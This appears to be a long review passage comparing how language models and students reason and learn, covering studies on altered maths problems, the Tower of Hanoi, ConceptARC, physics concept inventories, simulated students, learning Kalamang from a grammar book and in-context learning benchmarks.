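Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with new names and numbers on 20 of the open models. They used a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty, and found a significant change in only eight. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range of numbers didn't increase significantly. Once they accounted for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

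This doesn't prove that the other models were unaffected, because a real drop of a few points is hard to detect with only 100 original questions. That 22 of 25 models did worse is weaker evidence than it may look, because they were all tested on the same originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, most of the models would have dropped together. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results aren't significant under the assumptions some critics prefer. The reanalysis didn't cover questions with added irrelevant clauses, where the drops were far larger.

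No GSM-Symbolic scores seem to be available for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. We would probably learn little from testing them on problems with new numbers, since GPT-4o and o1-mini already scored about 95 percent on that test in 2024. It would be more useful to know how often irrelevant details still mislead them, as when a model subtracts kiwis from the total because they are small.

Some later tests have changed a condition in a problem so that the usual method fails. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) did this with primary-school problems and found that leading models, including a version of OpenAI's o1, tended to recite the usual solution anyway. Their accuracy often fell by more than 60 percent. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (2025) describes a similar error with an invented game, fric-frac-froe. Several models seemed to answer as if the game must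 end in a draw, as noughts and crosses does. The paper adds that mathematics students also try to force problems into methods they know.

### The Illusion of Thinking

A test can also make a problem longer without changing the principle. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks. The player moves all but the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest to its destination, and then moves the others on top of it. But *n* disks take at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

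In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles in increasing sizes. On the Tower of Hanoi, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks but began to fail at about eight. Every model's accuracy eventually fell to nearly zero on every puzzle. As the models approached that point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

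*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a rebuttal whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the test did not separate reasoning from the ability to produce a long answer. The models had to list every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens. With 15 disks, the shortest solution has 32,767 moves, which leaves fewer than two tokens per move, so no model could write it out.

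The rebuttal also objected that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs made up of an actor and an agent cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. With a boat that holds three people, five pairs can cross but six cannot, so a model's failure with six pairs is not evidence about its reasoning.

These objections explain the failures on the largest puzzles, but not on smaller ones. In the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the limit allows about 250 tokens per move. River Crossing with three pairs can be solved in 11 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed after about four. The same model made around 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi before its first error. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that it had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training, which would mean that familiarity mattered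 more than solution length.

One wrong move spoils the whole answer, which helps explain the sudden collapse. A model that got each move right 99.5 percent of the time would solve the five-disk puzzle 86 percent of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 28 percent, and the ten-disk puzzle less than 1 percent. Random slips can't explain everything, though, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error earlier with 12 disks than with ten. Models can also lose track of the puzzle well within the token limit. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B made an illegal move on step 23 of the seven-disk puzzle, and its output described the puzzle as finished after 63 moves, when at least 127 are necessary.

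The study therefore still shows that these models were unreliable at long, exact procedures even when they were given the method, but not that they failed to understand it. The rebuttal recommends accepting other kinds of solution, such as a program that produces the moves, which would test whether a model knows a method separately from whether it can carry it out. But many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model might write one from memory.

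Output limits still complicate such tests. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) counted answers that exceeded its output limit as wrong, and one of the seven models it tested often exceeded the limit even on problems of moderate size.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A right answer can also be misleading, because the solver may have used a rule that only happens to work. Researchers have studied this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside".

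In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models to state their rule as well as give the new grid. They then judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers had intended, a different rule that also fitted the examples, or a rule that didn't fit them.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle of a row, and OpenAI's o3 gave that rule. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was instead to find the colours that appeared least often, sort them by their code numbers and take the second. This rule fitted the examples and produced the right answer without using the colours' positions in the row.

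| Solver | Right answers | Share of right answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

The model o3 scored slightly higher than people but was much more likely to state a rule the designers hadn't intended. A model may not have used the rule it stated, but its grid agreed with its rule in more than 90 percent of the cases the researchers checked.

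The comparison with people is less secure. The researchers couldn't classify about 19 percent of the rules behind people's right answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the share of such rules for people would be about 26 percent, nearly the same as o3's, though this is very unlikely. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models received grids of numbers from 0 to 9, so only the models could sort colours by their code numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested what people would do with the numbers.

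When the models received pictures, o3's score fell to 29.2 percent, but o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 percent of the puzzles. It often recognised the idea but failed to draw the grid correctly, so its score here understated what it had grasped.

*ConceptARC at Scale*, from November 2026, has ten test grids for each of its 1,600 new puzzles, because a rule that works by luck on one grid will probably fail on others. A program builds each puzzle from a scene, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, the program might select the objects inside a rectangle and recolour them. If it selects the objects above a reference object instead, the puzzle tests "above and below".

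The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 83 percent on "center" and 73 percent on "above and below", but only 40 percent on "order", 36 percent on "same and different" and 33 percent on "count". The eight language models averaged 31 percent on the new puzzles, compared with 54 percent on the original ConceptARC. Contamination may explain some of the difference, because the originals have been public since 2023. The new puzzles may also be harder. In the counting puzzles, for instance, the solver has to show the count as stripes over the grid instead of as a separate bar.

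Unlike Beger and colleagues' study, *ConceptARC at Scale* didn't collect the models' rules, so it can't show how often right answers came from unintended rules. But it suggests that three examples may be too few to rule out such rules. The researchers trained a small network only on these puzzles. It solved all ten test grids for 2 percent of puzzles when it had three examples of each, and for 58 percent when it had 24. The network learned by changing its weights, though, so a language model that reads the examples in its context might benefit less from extra examples.

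### What people do with altered problems

Whether models are unusually fragile depends on how well people cope with the same changes. *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (Nikolaiev, Stathopoulos and Teufel, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 35 Ukrainian pupils and undergraduates aged 13 to 18, all with experience of mathematics competitions. The test used 25 problems about counting arrangements, each written in five ways, and each person saw only one version of each problem. The results below are for the best five people in each group of seven.

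| Version | GPT-4 | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usual wording | 82% | 78% |
| Formal mathematical wording | 94% | 63% |
| Irrelevant details added | 77% | 64% |
| Larger numbers | 67% | 70% |
| Retold as a story | 70% | 74% |

The wording of the problems may have affected the students as well as GPT-4. Nikolaiev and colleagues concluded that it affected only GPT-4, because the differences between the students' scores weren't statistically significant. But those scores varied by 15 points, and a study with 25 problems can easily miss a difference of that size. Irrelevant details lowered the students' score by 14 points and GPT-4's by only 5.

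GPT-4 and the students had different weaknesses. In one story problem, a knight takes one of three roads to a town, where he can choose from seven horses, and then one of five roads to the next town. All five students correctly found 15 routes, but GPT-4 multiplied by the number of horses on all five attempts and got 105. Another problem, about sharing nine pearls among three girls, had a formal version about drawing balls. GPT-4 gave the correct answer to the formal version, 55, every time. None of the students did, because they counted the same set of balls more than once when it was drawn in a different order.

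Shojaee and colleagues note that people did better on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination than on the 2024 one, but models did worse. The newer exam was probably no harder, so the models may have done better on the older one because it was in their training data.

Pupils also have trouble when the real situation makes the usual calculation wrong. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports that pupils may give an answer they know makes no sense because they think a mathematics lesson calls for a number. A pupil who subtracts the small kiwis may likewise assume that the teacher mentioned them for a reason. Training on thousands of exercises in which every number matters could lead a model to treat the small kiwis as relevant too.

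### Why a lower score doesn't prove memorisation

A model that has only memorised the original problems should do well on them and badly on altered versions, but other weaknesses can produce the same pattern. Długosz and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by asking the eight affected models to present their answers differently. Microsoft's Phi-2 no longer did significantly worse on the altered problems when it wrote a program and let the computer do the arithmetic, so its difficulty was probably with larger numbers. Google's Gemma-2b improved in the same way when it had to list the given quantities first, which suggests that it had been losing track of them. The researchers found a better explanation than patterns learned in training for all but two of the models. These diagnoses are tentative, since a change of format can affect a model for other reasons.

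*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports a case that memorisation does not explain well. The problem asks how many hours someone spends writing to pen pals each week. When the solution had to be built step by step in code, the answer was wrong in all eight trials of the original problem but in only three of eight trials of the modified one. Reasoning in ordinary language gave the right answer every time. Memorisation should have made the original problem easier than the modified one.

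A solver can also remember an answer and still understand the problem. A teacher who has set the kiwi problem for years knows that the answer is 190, and can still solve it with new numbers. Testers can find out whether a model can do this by changing the problem repeatedly. Success across many changes is good evidence that the model hasn't just stored the answer, although it may still be using a rule that no student would think of.

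When the model fails, an examiner can ask whether a small kiwi is still a kiwi, a hint much like the reminder that Mary doesn't know about the mould. If the model still subtracts the five small ones, the second mistake is much stronger evidence than the first that it doesn't understand what the problem asks it to count. Someone who needs the right total should count the first answer as a failure even if the hint works, unless they plan to give the hint every time.

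## Whether models make the mistakes students make

A pupil might also subtract the five small kiwis, and a teacher would want to know why, because the particular wrong answer often shows what the student was thinking. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that needs ¾ of a cup of chili powder per batch, so nine cups make 12 batches. A student who writes 27 has probably multiplied 9 by 3 and ignored the rest of the fraction, while one who writes 1/12 has probably divided the wrong way round, so the two need different help.

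The most revealing errors come from a misconception, such as Benny's rule for decimals, which is a stable wrong idea that produces predictable errors across many questions. If models had only the misconceptions people have (F_l = F_h in Mancoridis and colleagues' notation), teachers could use their experience with students to guess where a model would fail.

### The Force Concept Inventory

A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test whose wrong options are based on mistakes researchers have seen students make. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. It has 30 questions about force and motion. Hestenes and his colleagues listed 28 misconceptions that a student's wrong answers can suggest.

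In one question, a large truck collides head-on with a small car, and the student must compare the forces during the collision. The wrong options are that the truck exerts the greater force, that the car does, that only the truck exerts a force, and that neither exerts a force because the car just gets in the way. A student who says the truck exerts the greater force probably believes that heavier or more active objects exert more force. One who says that neither exerts a force may think that obstacles can't push back.

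When a truck and a car collide, they exert equal forces on each other, by Newton's third law. The collision affects the car more because acceleration is force divided by mass, so if the truck is ten times as heavy, the car's velocity changes ten times as much. Hestenes reported in 1998 that nearly 80 percent of students could state this law at the start of an introductory college course, but fewer than 15 percent fully understood it at the end. So students, like the models in the potemkin tests, can state a principle and then fail to use it.

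### ChatGPT as a beginner

In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave ChatGPT the Force Concept Inventory in January 2023, with written descriptions in place of the pictures. ChatGPT scored 18 out of 30, the suggested threshold for a student who has just grasped the basics of Newtonian mechanics.

Several of ChatGPT's errors looked like ones students make. On three questions, it answered as if a push immediately sends an object in the direction of the push, whatever the object was doing before. On another, it answered as if the object returns to its earlier motion once the push ends. On two more, it answered that the more active of two objects exerts the greater force, like a student who says a truck exerts more force on a car than the car exerts on the truck.

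Kortemeyer also tested ChatGPT on much of his first-year course. It got 47 percent on the final exam and full marks plus a bonus for programming. It got 55 percent on the homework, making arithmetic errors in 25 of 51 numerical problems. Its total of about 55 percent earned a grade of 1.5 out of 4, enough to pass the course but below the average of 2 that students need to graduate. He concluded that ChatGPT had many of the "preconceptions and errors of a beginning learner", perhaps because its training data included students' online discussions.

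The inventory's wrong options are designed to match misconceptions, so anyone who gets 12 questions wrong will seem to have some, even if they guessed. The related errors about pushes are better evidence of a misconception, since a misconception should affect more than one question, but there were only four such errors and Kortemeyer gave the test once.

### Inventories as pictures, in 35 languages

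A much larger study, *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o on screenshots of 54 physics inventories in every available translation. GPT-4o averaged 71 percent in English, and in 69 percent of the comparisons it beat the published average for students who had taken the relevant course. On the Force Concept Inventory, its scores ranged from 74 percent in Portuguese to 20 percent in Punjabi, the score expected from guessing.

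GPT-4o had trouble interpreting pictures, which is not a typical difficulty for students. It correctly answered 81 percent of text-only questions and 79 percent of questions with a picture it didn't need, but only 49 percent of questions that required the picture.

The researchers asked every question three times. When GPT-4o gave two wrong answers, they matched 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choices among the four wrong options. When all three answers were wrong, they were identical for 53 percent of questions, compared with about 6 percent by chance. GPT-4o was therefore not guessing at random. But one model repeating its own mistake is different from many students making the same mistake, and the study didn't check whether the wrong options GPT-4o chose most often were also the ones students chose most often.

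### An inventory that was not online

*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbots with students on 21 questions about relative motion. Nobody had yet put the questions online, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. Each model answered screenshots of the questions 30 times. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 89 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 73 percent, while 267 first-year physics students averaged 62 percent. GPT-5.2 scored 73 percent with its reasoning switched off, and 85 to 86 percent with it on.

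In one question, Alice is on a boat moving along a river while a drone flies straight across it. Students must compare the drone's speed as seen by Alice with its speed as seen by Roberto, who is sitting on a bridge. If Roberto sees the drone move at *v* and the boat's speed is *u*, Alice sees it move at √(*v*² + *u*²), which is always greater than *v*. About 84 percent of students got this right. GPT-5.2 answered all 30 times that it was impossible to tell without knowing the speeds. Its physics was correct, but it had misread the drawing as showing the drone flying partly along the river, in which case the answer would depend on the speeds.

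These are the most common wrong answers on five questions that GPT-5.2 often got wrong, with the share of all responses that each received:

| Question | GPT-5.2 | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone crossing a river | C (100%) | B (9%) |
| Liquid on a frictionless slope | E (93%) | A (30%) |
| Liquid on a slope with friction | A (70%) | C (24%) |
| Pendulum in free fall | B (40%) | A (27%) |
| Orbital motion | D (57%) | A (10%) |

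GPT-5.2 made errors on 11 questions in the test, Gemini 3 Pro on five and Gemini 3 Flash on four. In seven of these 20 cases, the model's most common wrong answer was also the students' most common wrong answer. A model that chose wrong options at random would match the students about as often on questions with four options. GPT-5.2 had four of the seven matches, all on questions that it usually got right. On the questions that it usually got wrong, its most common wrong answer always differed from the students'.

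Tufino and colleagues also found that the models' wrong answers were concentrated on one option, while the students' were spread over several. This is weaker evidence of a difference, because the students were 267 different people and each model's answers came from a single system. One student who answered the same question 30 times would probably be consistent too.

Most of the models' errors came from misreading the drawings, so a test with fewer drawings might have shown more overlap with students. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.2 got the pendulum question right every time, up from 60 percent of the time, but it still nearly always failed the drone question.

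### Wrong answers to written questions

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, used 3,202 four-option multiple-choice questions from six subject areas, including mathematics, biology and reading comprehension. They knew how many students had chosen each option, and recorded the probability that Llama and Qwen models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights gave to each one.

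The probabilities that models with at least 7 billion weights gave to each wrong option had a correlation of 0.28 to 0.37 with the shares of students who chose it. When a model answered wrongly, it chose the students' most popular wrong option 49 to 59 percent of the time and their least popular 12 to 19 percent of the time. Choosing at random would give 33 percent for each.

The largest Qwen model made far fewer errors than the smallest, but its errors were slightly more like students' errors. The smallest model chose the students' most common wrong answer in 52 percent of its 1,781 errors, and the largest did so in 59 percent of its 435.

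How the researchers presented the options mattered more. The figures above come from showing the models all four options together. When the researchers instead measured the probability each model assigned to each answer's text given only the question, the correlation fell to between 0.13 and 0.18, and the models chose the students' most common wrong answer in only 39 to 44 percent of their errors.

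Models and students would agree on some wrong answers even without shared misconceptions, because both avoid absurd options. So although these models and students often chose the same wrong answers to written questions, this does not show that they shared misconceptions. On the physics questions with drawings, their wrong answers matched little better than chance.

### What students find hard

Exam writers need to know how hard a question will be, and normally find out by trying it on students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models more than 4,000 questions from four exams, along with the correct answers, and asked them to estimate how difficult the questions were. The researchers compared each model's ranking with the questions' difficulty for real candidates, using a correlation that is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they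 are unrelated.

They also treated the models as a class of candidates and ranked the questions by how often the models got them wrong. The first four columns of figures below are correlations with human difficulty. The last column shows how many questions in the hardest third for people were easy for models, meaning more than 90 percent of the models solved them.

| Exam | Average model's estimates | GPT-4.1's estimates | GPT-5's estimates | Models' own errors | Hard for people, easy for models |
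| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 32% |

GPT-4.1 had the best average, 0.44. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, although it was better at answering the questions. The models agreed with one another more than with the human results, and the advanced ones tended to underestimate how hard the questions were.

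Li and colleagues call the problem a "curse of knowledge", since a model that answers a question easily has little basis for judging how a student would struggle with it. They say that models' own errors match human difficulty even less well than the models' estimates of it do, which is true of GPT-4.1, but for the average model the two match almost equally well. The mismatch comes mainly from questions that are hard for people and easy for models. Among the third of questions that people found easiest, at most 1.3 percent on any exam were answered wrongly by more than half of the models.

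Telling a model to act as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 fell from 92.4 to 91.4 percent on SAT mathematics, and GPT-4.1 rose from 88.8 to 91.5 percent on SAT reading and writing. The instructions barely described a weak student and included no examples of real errors, so a fuller description might have worked better.

Having models play students improved their difficulty estimates when Li and colleagues averaged the estimates over several roles, including weak, average and strong students. The mean correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's rose from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers think the gain came from averaging out noise, not from the models learning to see the questions as students do.

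### Predicting a particular student's answer

A tutor has to anticipate the mistakes of one student, not just those of students in general. Worden and colleagues tested whether models can do this, using records of 5,000 school pupils doing mathematics exercises online. They sampled 500 pupils and showed four open models each pupil's earlier work on at least 50 problems. The models had to predict whether the pupil would get another problem right and exactly what the pupil would answer. In a separate test with 236 multiple-choice questions, the models had to pick the wrong option that pupils chose most often.

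| Model | Predicted right or wrong correctly | Predicted the exact answer when it was wrong | Picked the most common wrong option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.2% | 10.1% | 35.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.3% | 3.7% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct | 54.0% | 13.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 55.8% | 12.9% | 40.2% |

Someone who always predicted success would have scored 51.3 percent in the first column, and someone who guessed would have scored 35.8 percent in the last. Seeing more of a pupil's history, up to 400 problems, didn't help the models predict success.

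The first column makes the models look worse than they might in a classroom. The researchers took one problem that the pupil got right and one that the pupil got wrong from each run of ten, if the run had both. A model therefore gained little from noticing that a pupil was strong or weak overall, which would normally help.

The bias towards success is more worrying. Llama correctly predicted 85.4 percent of the pupils' successes but only 12.6 percent of their failures, so it usually predicted success whether or not the pupil succeeded. The low rates for predicting exact wrong answers are partly due to the difficulty of the task, since most problems had a blank in which a pupil could write anything. But three of the four models also did worse than chance at picking the option that pupils chose least often, where there were only a few possible answers.

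Worden and colleagues cite research in which pupils learned more from teachers who could predict their most common wrong answers. Knowing the subject isn't enough to predict these answers. A model can divide 9 by ¾ but fail to predict that a pupil is likely to write 27.

### Simulated students and tutors

Researchers want to test teaching methods on simulated students because studies with real ones are expensive. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can't "unknow" expert methods when it plays a novice. It recommends specifying which concepts and methods the simulated student may use, and which misconceptions it has. *StudentSim* (2026) cites studies in which simulated students differed from real ones in how often they solved problems and in the errors they made. Teachers also found the simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and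 too sophisticated in their language.

Training a model further on students' work, or fine-tuning it, seems to help more than giving it instructions. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning makes simulations substantially more realistic, and *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) lists several projects that trained models to predict students' errors in mathematics. A misconception can also be written as a program. Benny's rule for decimals, for example, would take only a few lines of code, which could then produce his wrong answer to any problem.

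Simulating a student takes more than a realistic wrong answer. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) examines whether a simulated misconception persists when a tutor responds to it. Benny still held to his rule after weeks of remedial work. If a simulated Benny abandoned it at the first hint, almost any tutor would look effective.

Using a model as the tutor raises a different problem, because the model may get questions wrong that students find easy. A student who asked GPT-5.2 about the drone would have received the same wrong answer every time. Even a right answer can come with a bad explanation. In one response about the liquid on a rough slope, GPT-5.2 wrote that the surface would tilt more steeply than the slope, which is impossible. It then picked the correct option because it had misread the drawing.

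A tutor doesn't have to predict every mistake, since it can ask students to explain their work, as Erlwanger did with Benny. But an AI tutor would also have to recognise the faulty rule in a student's explanation, which is a different skill from predicting what the student will write.

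## How models learn a subject compared with how students do

Benny's wrong rules made more sense once Erlwanger had seen that he learned alone, from worksheets, and that his answers had to match an answer key. Knowing how a model learned a subject may also help us guess where its knowledge will fail. People already compare how models and students learn. An American judge has compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has compared models to a student who practises only for programming contests.

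### How much text it takes

News reports in August 2026, based on interviews with researchers rather than a new experiment, said that babies learn language far more efficiently than language models do. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank, who says that toddlers begin to produce sentences after about 10 to 30 million words. He says that training GPT-2 on 30 million words produces "a nonsense generator."

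If a child has heard 30 million words by the age of two and a half, which is Frank's upper figure, then at the same rate a twenty-year-old would have encountered roughly 240 million. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens. One trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words, about 3,000 times as many as the twenty-year-old has encountered.

A child and a model differ in more than the number of words they learn from. A child also sees and handles the things people talk about, can ask questions, and has a brain shaped by evolution, while a network usually starts with random weights. But the model's text covers far more subjects and languages than any student takes on. We can conclude from the ratio that the two learn differently, but not how much text a better-designed network would need.

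Some researchers train networks on what children hear. Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) reported in the Russian magazine N + 1 in November on a network that learned from recordings of a thousand days of sound around infants. Its vocabulary grew at the same pace as real children's. Vocabulary growth is a narrower achievement than producing sentences, and much narrower than learning a school subject.

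A student doesn't start physics from nothing, so it may be fairer to compare a trained model with an educated adult by giving both the same textbook on a subject new to them.

### Kalamang from one book

*A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could learn to translate a language from reference materials placed in their context. It used Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so models could hardly have learned it in training. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the materials were a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 sentences with translations. The models had to translate short sentences into and out of Kalamang.

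A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials also took the test. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, measure how much a translation's letter sequences overlap with those of a reference translation. The person scored 51.6 translating into English and 57.0 translating into Kalamang, while the best model scores were 44.7 and 45.8. Google later reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, did about as well as the person.

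This human baseline is shaky, as Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. It comes from one person, who translated only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction and may have picked up some Kalamang from the test itself. Google then asked the same person, who isn't fluent in Kalamang, to rate the model's translations alongside their own.

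Aycock and colleagues were more interested in what the model had learned from. In the Kalamang sentence *bal se sor=at na* ("the dog ate the fish"), *sor* means fish and the ending *-at* marks it as the object. A student who reads this explanation can put *-at* on other nouns. A model might instead copy *sor=at* from the example whenever it translates a sentence about eating a fish.

To separate the two, they split the book into its examples and its explanations, and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash separately. They scored the translations with a measure that also takes word order into account, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones:

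| Material in the context | Into Kalamang | Into English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The explanations make up about four-fifths of the book, but adding them to the examples did not improve translation into English. They seemed to add 3.6 points to the score for translation into Kalamang, but the researchers closed most of that gap without any explanations by laying out the examples neatly with word-by-word notes, which scored 33.7. Across their tests, scores rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the context. The researchers think the explanations helped mainly by containing more Kalamang words.

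They also spent an hour training a small translation program on the book's sentence pairs. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini scored with the whole book, even though it never saw an explanation of the grammar. So a score of 34 is no evidence that a system has followed the grammar.

Translation may be the wrong test for a grammar book, so Aycock and colleagues asked Gemini to label each part of a Kalamang word with its meaning or grammatical role, which is closer to what the book teaches. Gemini got 45.4 percent right with the examples, 40.1 percent with the whole book and 21.0 percent with only the explanations. It did best, at 46.1 percent, with the examples and a long list of grammatical features of Kalamang and English, such as word order. They conclude that models can use grammar when it comes in a suitable form, but a gain of 0.7 points over the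 examples alone, on 97 sentences, is weak evidence for that.

These results suggest, tentatively, that people and models learn to translate in different ways. People usually learn to solve problems more efficiently from worked examples with explanations than by discovering the method themselves, whereas Gemini learned mostly from examples without explanations. But no groups of people tried to learn from each half of the book separately. The book is also a linguist's description of Kalamang rather than a course in it, so many students would turn to the examples too. Gemini 1.5 Flash is also a 2024 model that didn't write out its reasoning at length. A present-day reasoning model might look up the rule for *-at* and apply it.

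### New rules in the context

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from one language to 500 bodies of unfamiliar material, including the laws of an invented country, a new programming language and data on electrons spiralling through a magnetic field. Experts invented the material, altered real facts or drew on obscure sources. Without the material, the model tested solved less than 1 percent of the tasks using what it had learned in training.

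Ten leading models solved an average of 17.2 percent of the 1,899 tasks when given the material. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, with 23.7 percent. The scores are from February 2026, and developers have since released much stronger models.

The marking was strict, because an answer counts only if it meets all of a task's yes-or-no criteria, and each task has 16.6 of them on average. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 92 percent of the time would solve about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.1 may therefore have learned more than a quarter of the material, even though it solved only 23.7 percent of the tasks. The score also doesn't show that models learn worse than people, because Dou and colleagues describe this kind of learning as natural to humans but report scores only for models.

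One task gave models the manual for a drone delivery system. The user wanted to send hazardous cargo in gusting wind and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that doesn't exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its safe alternative left out the compulsory request for airspace and didn't specify which drone to send or where. It had used the manual to spot a violation but not to write a complete plan, much as models in the potemkin tests could define a concept and then misapply it.

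Models did worst when they had to work out a rule from data or a simulation instead of reading it, solving about 12 percent of those tasks. This is slightly at odds with the Kalamang results, where examples helped more than stated rules. But the tasks are very different. A translator can get partial credit for reusing words from similar sentences, while a physicist can't calculate an electron's next path without finding the law behind it.

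Organising the material better doesn't seem to be an easy fix. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve methods on CL-bench and found limited gains over supplying the full text. It also traced 95.5 percent of the requirements it examined to the task or its context, so the information was nearly always available. On *CLBench-V*, a similar test with pictures, the best of six models scored only 0.28 out of 1.

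### What remains after the lesson

A student who has studied Kalamang for a month still remembers some of it the next morning, but a model that has just translated from the book retains none of it in the next conversation because its weights haven't changed. For the model to use the material again, someone has to store it and supply it again, or train the model on it.

A model trained on a fact stated in one direction may fail to recall it in the other. Berglund and colleagues described this "reversal curse" in 2023. They trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and the models then couldn't answer who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. Models could answer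 correctly when the fact was in their context, so they could make the inference but hadn't stored the fact in a form that worked both ways.

People also find some things harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet or a list of foreign words. But a student who had really learned that Hawthorne composed the piece could probably answer the reversed question. Researchers later reduced the effect by including reversed text in the training data, and the 2023 figures shouldn't be taken to describe current models.

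Training a network on new material can also make it worse at things it did well before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Cartridges* proposes a way to avoid this, called self-study. The model generates conversations about a document, and software uses them to train a compact memory that the model can later load in place of the document. The model's own weights don't change. The researchers tried the method on the Kalamang book, among other texts.

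Most systems in use rely on simpler methods. They keep the whole history in the context, have the model write notes, save facts automatically and retrieve the relevant ones, or replace old text with a summary, which is called compaction. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), which is unrelated to CL-bench, compares these methods on sequences of tasks in which earlier experience should help with later ones. On its mid-2026 leaderboard, systems that just kept the history took the top two places, with scores of 0.196 and 0.189, but a coding agent that uses compaction was close behind at 0.185. Keeping the whole history works only until the context is full, however, and models on CL-bench did worse as their material got longer.

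### Getting better with practice

Notes help a model only if it writes down the right things. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests this with Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card game about exploring a wilderness. The game's main difficulty is fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Models played the same opening section up to 30 times and could take notes. They were told that only the last fifth of the games would count.

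In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were no better at the end than at the start. Opus and GPT-5.5 took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few decks, although the choice of deck could double the best possible score. When given a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of, they gained only 2 to 3.5 more objectives out of 21.

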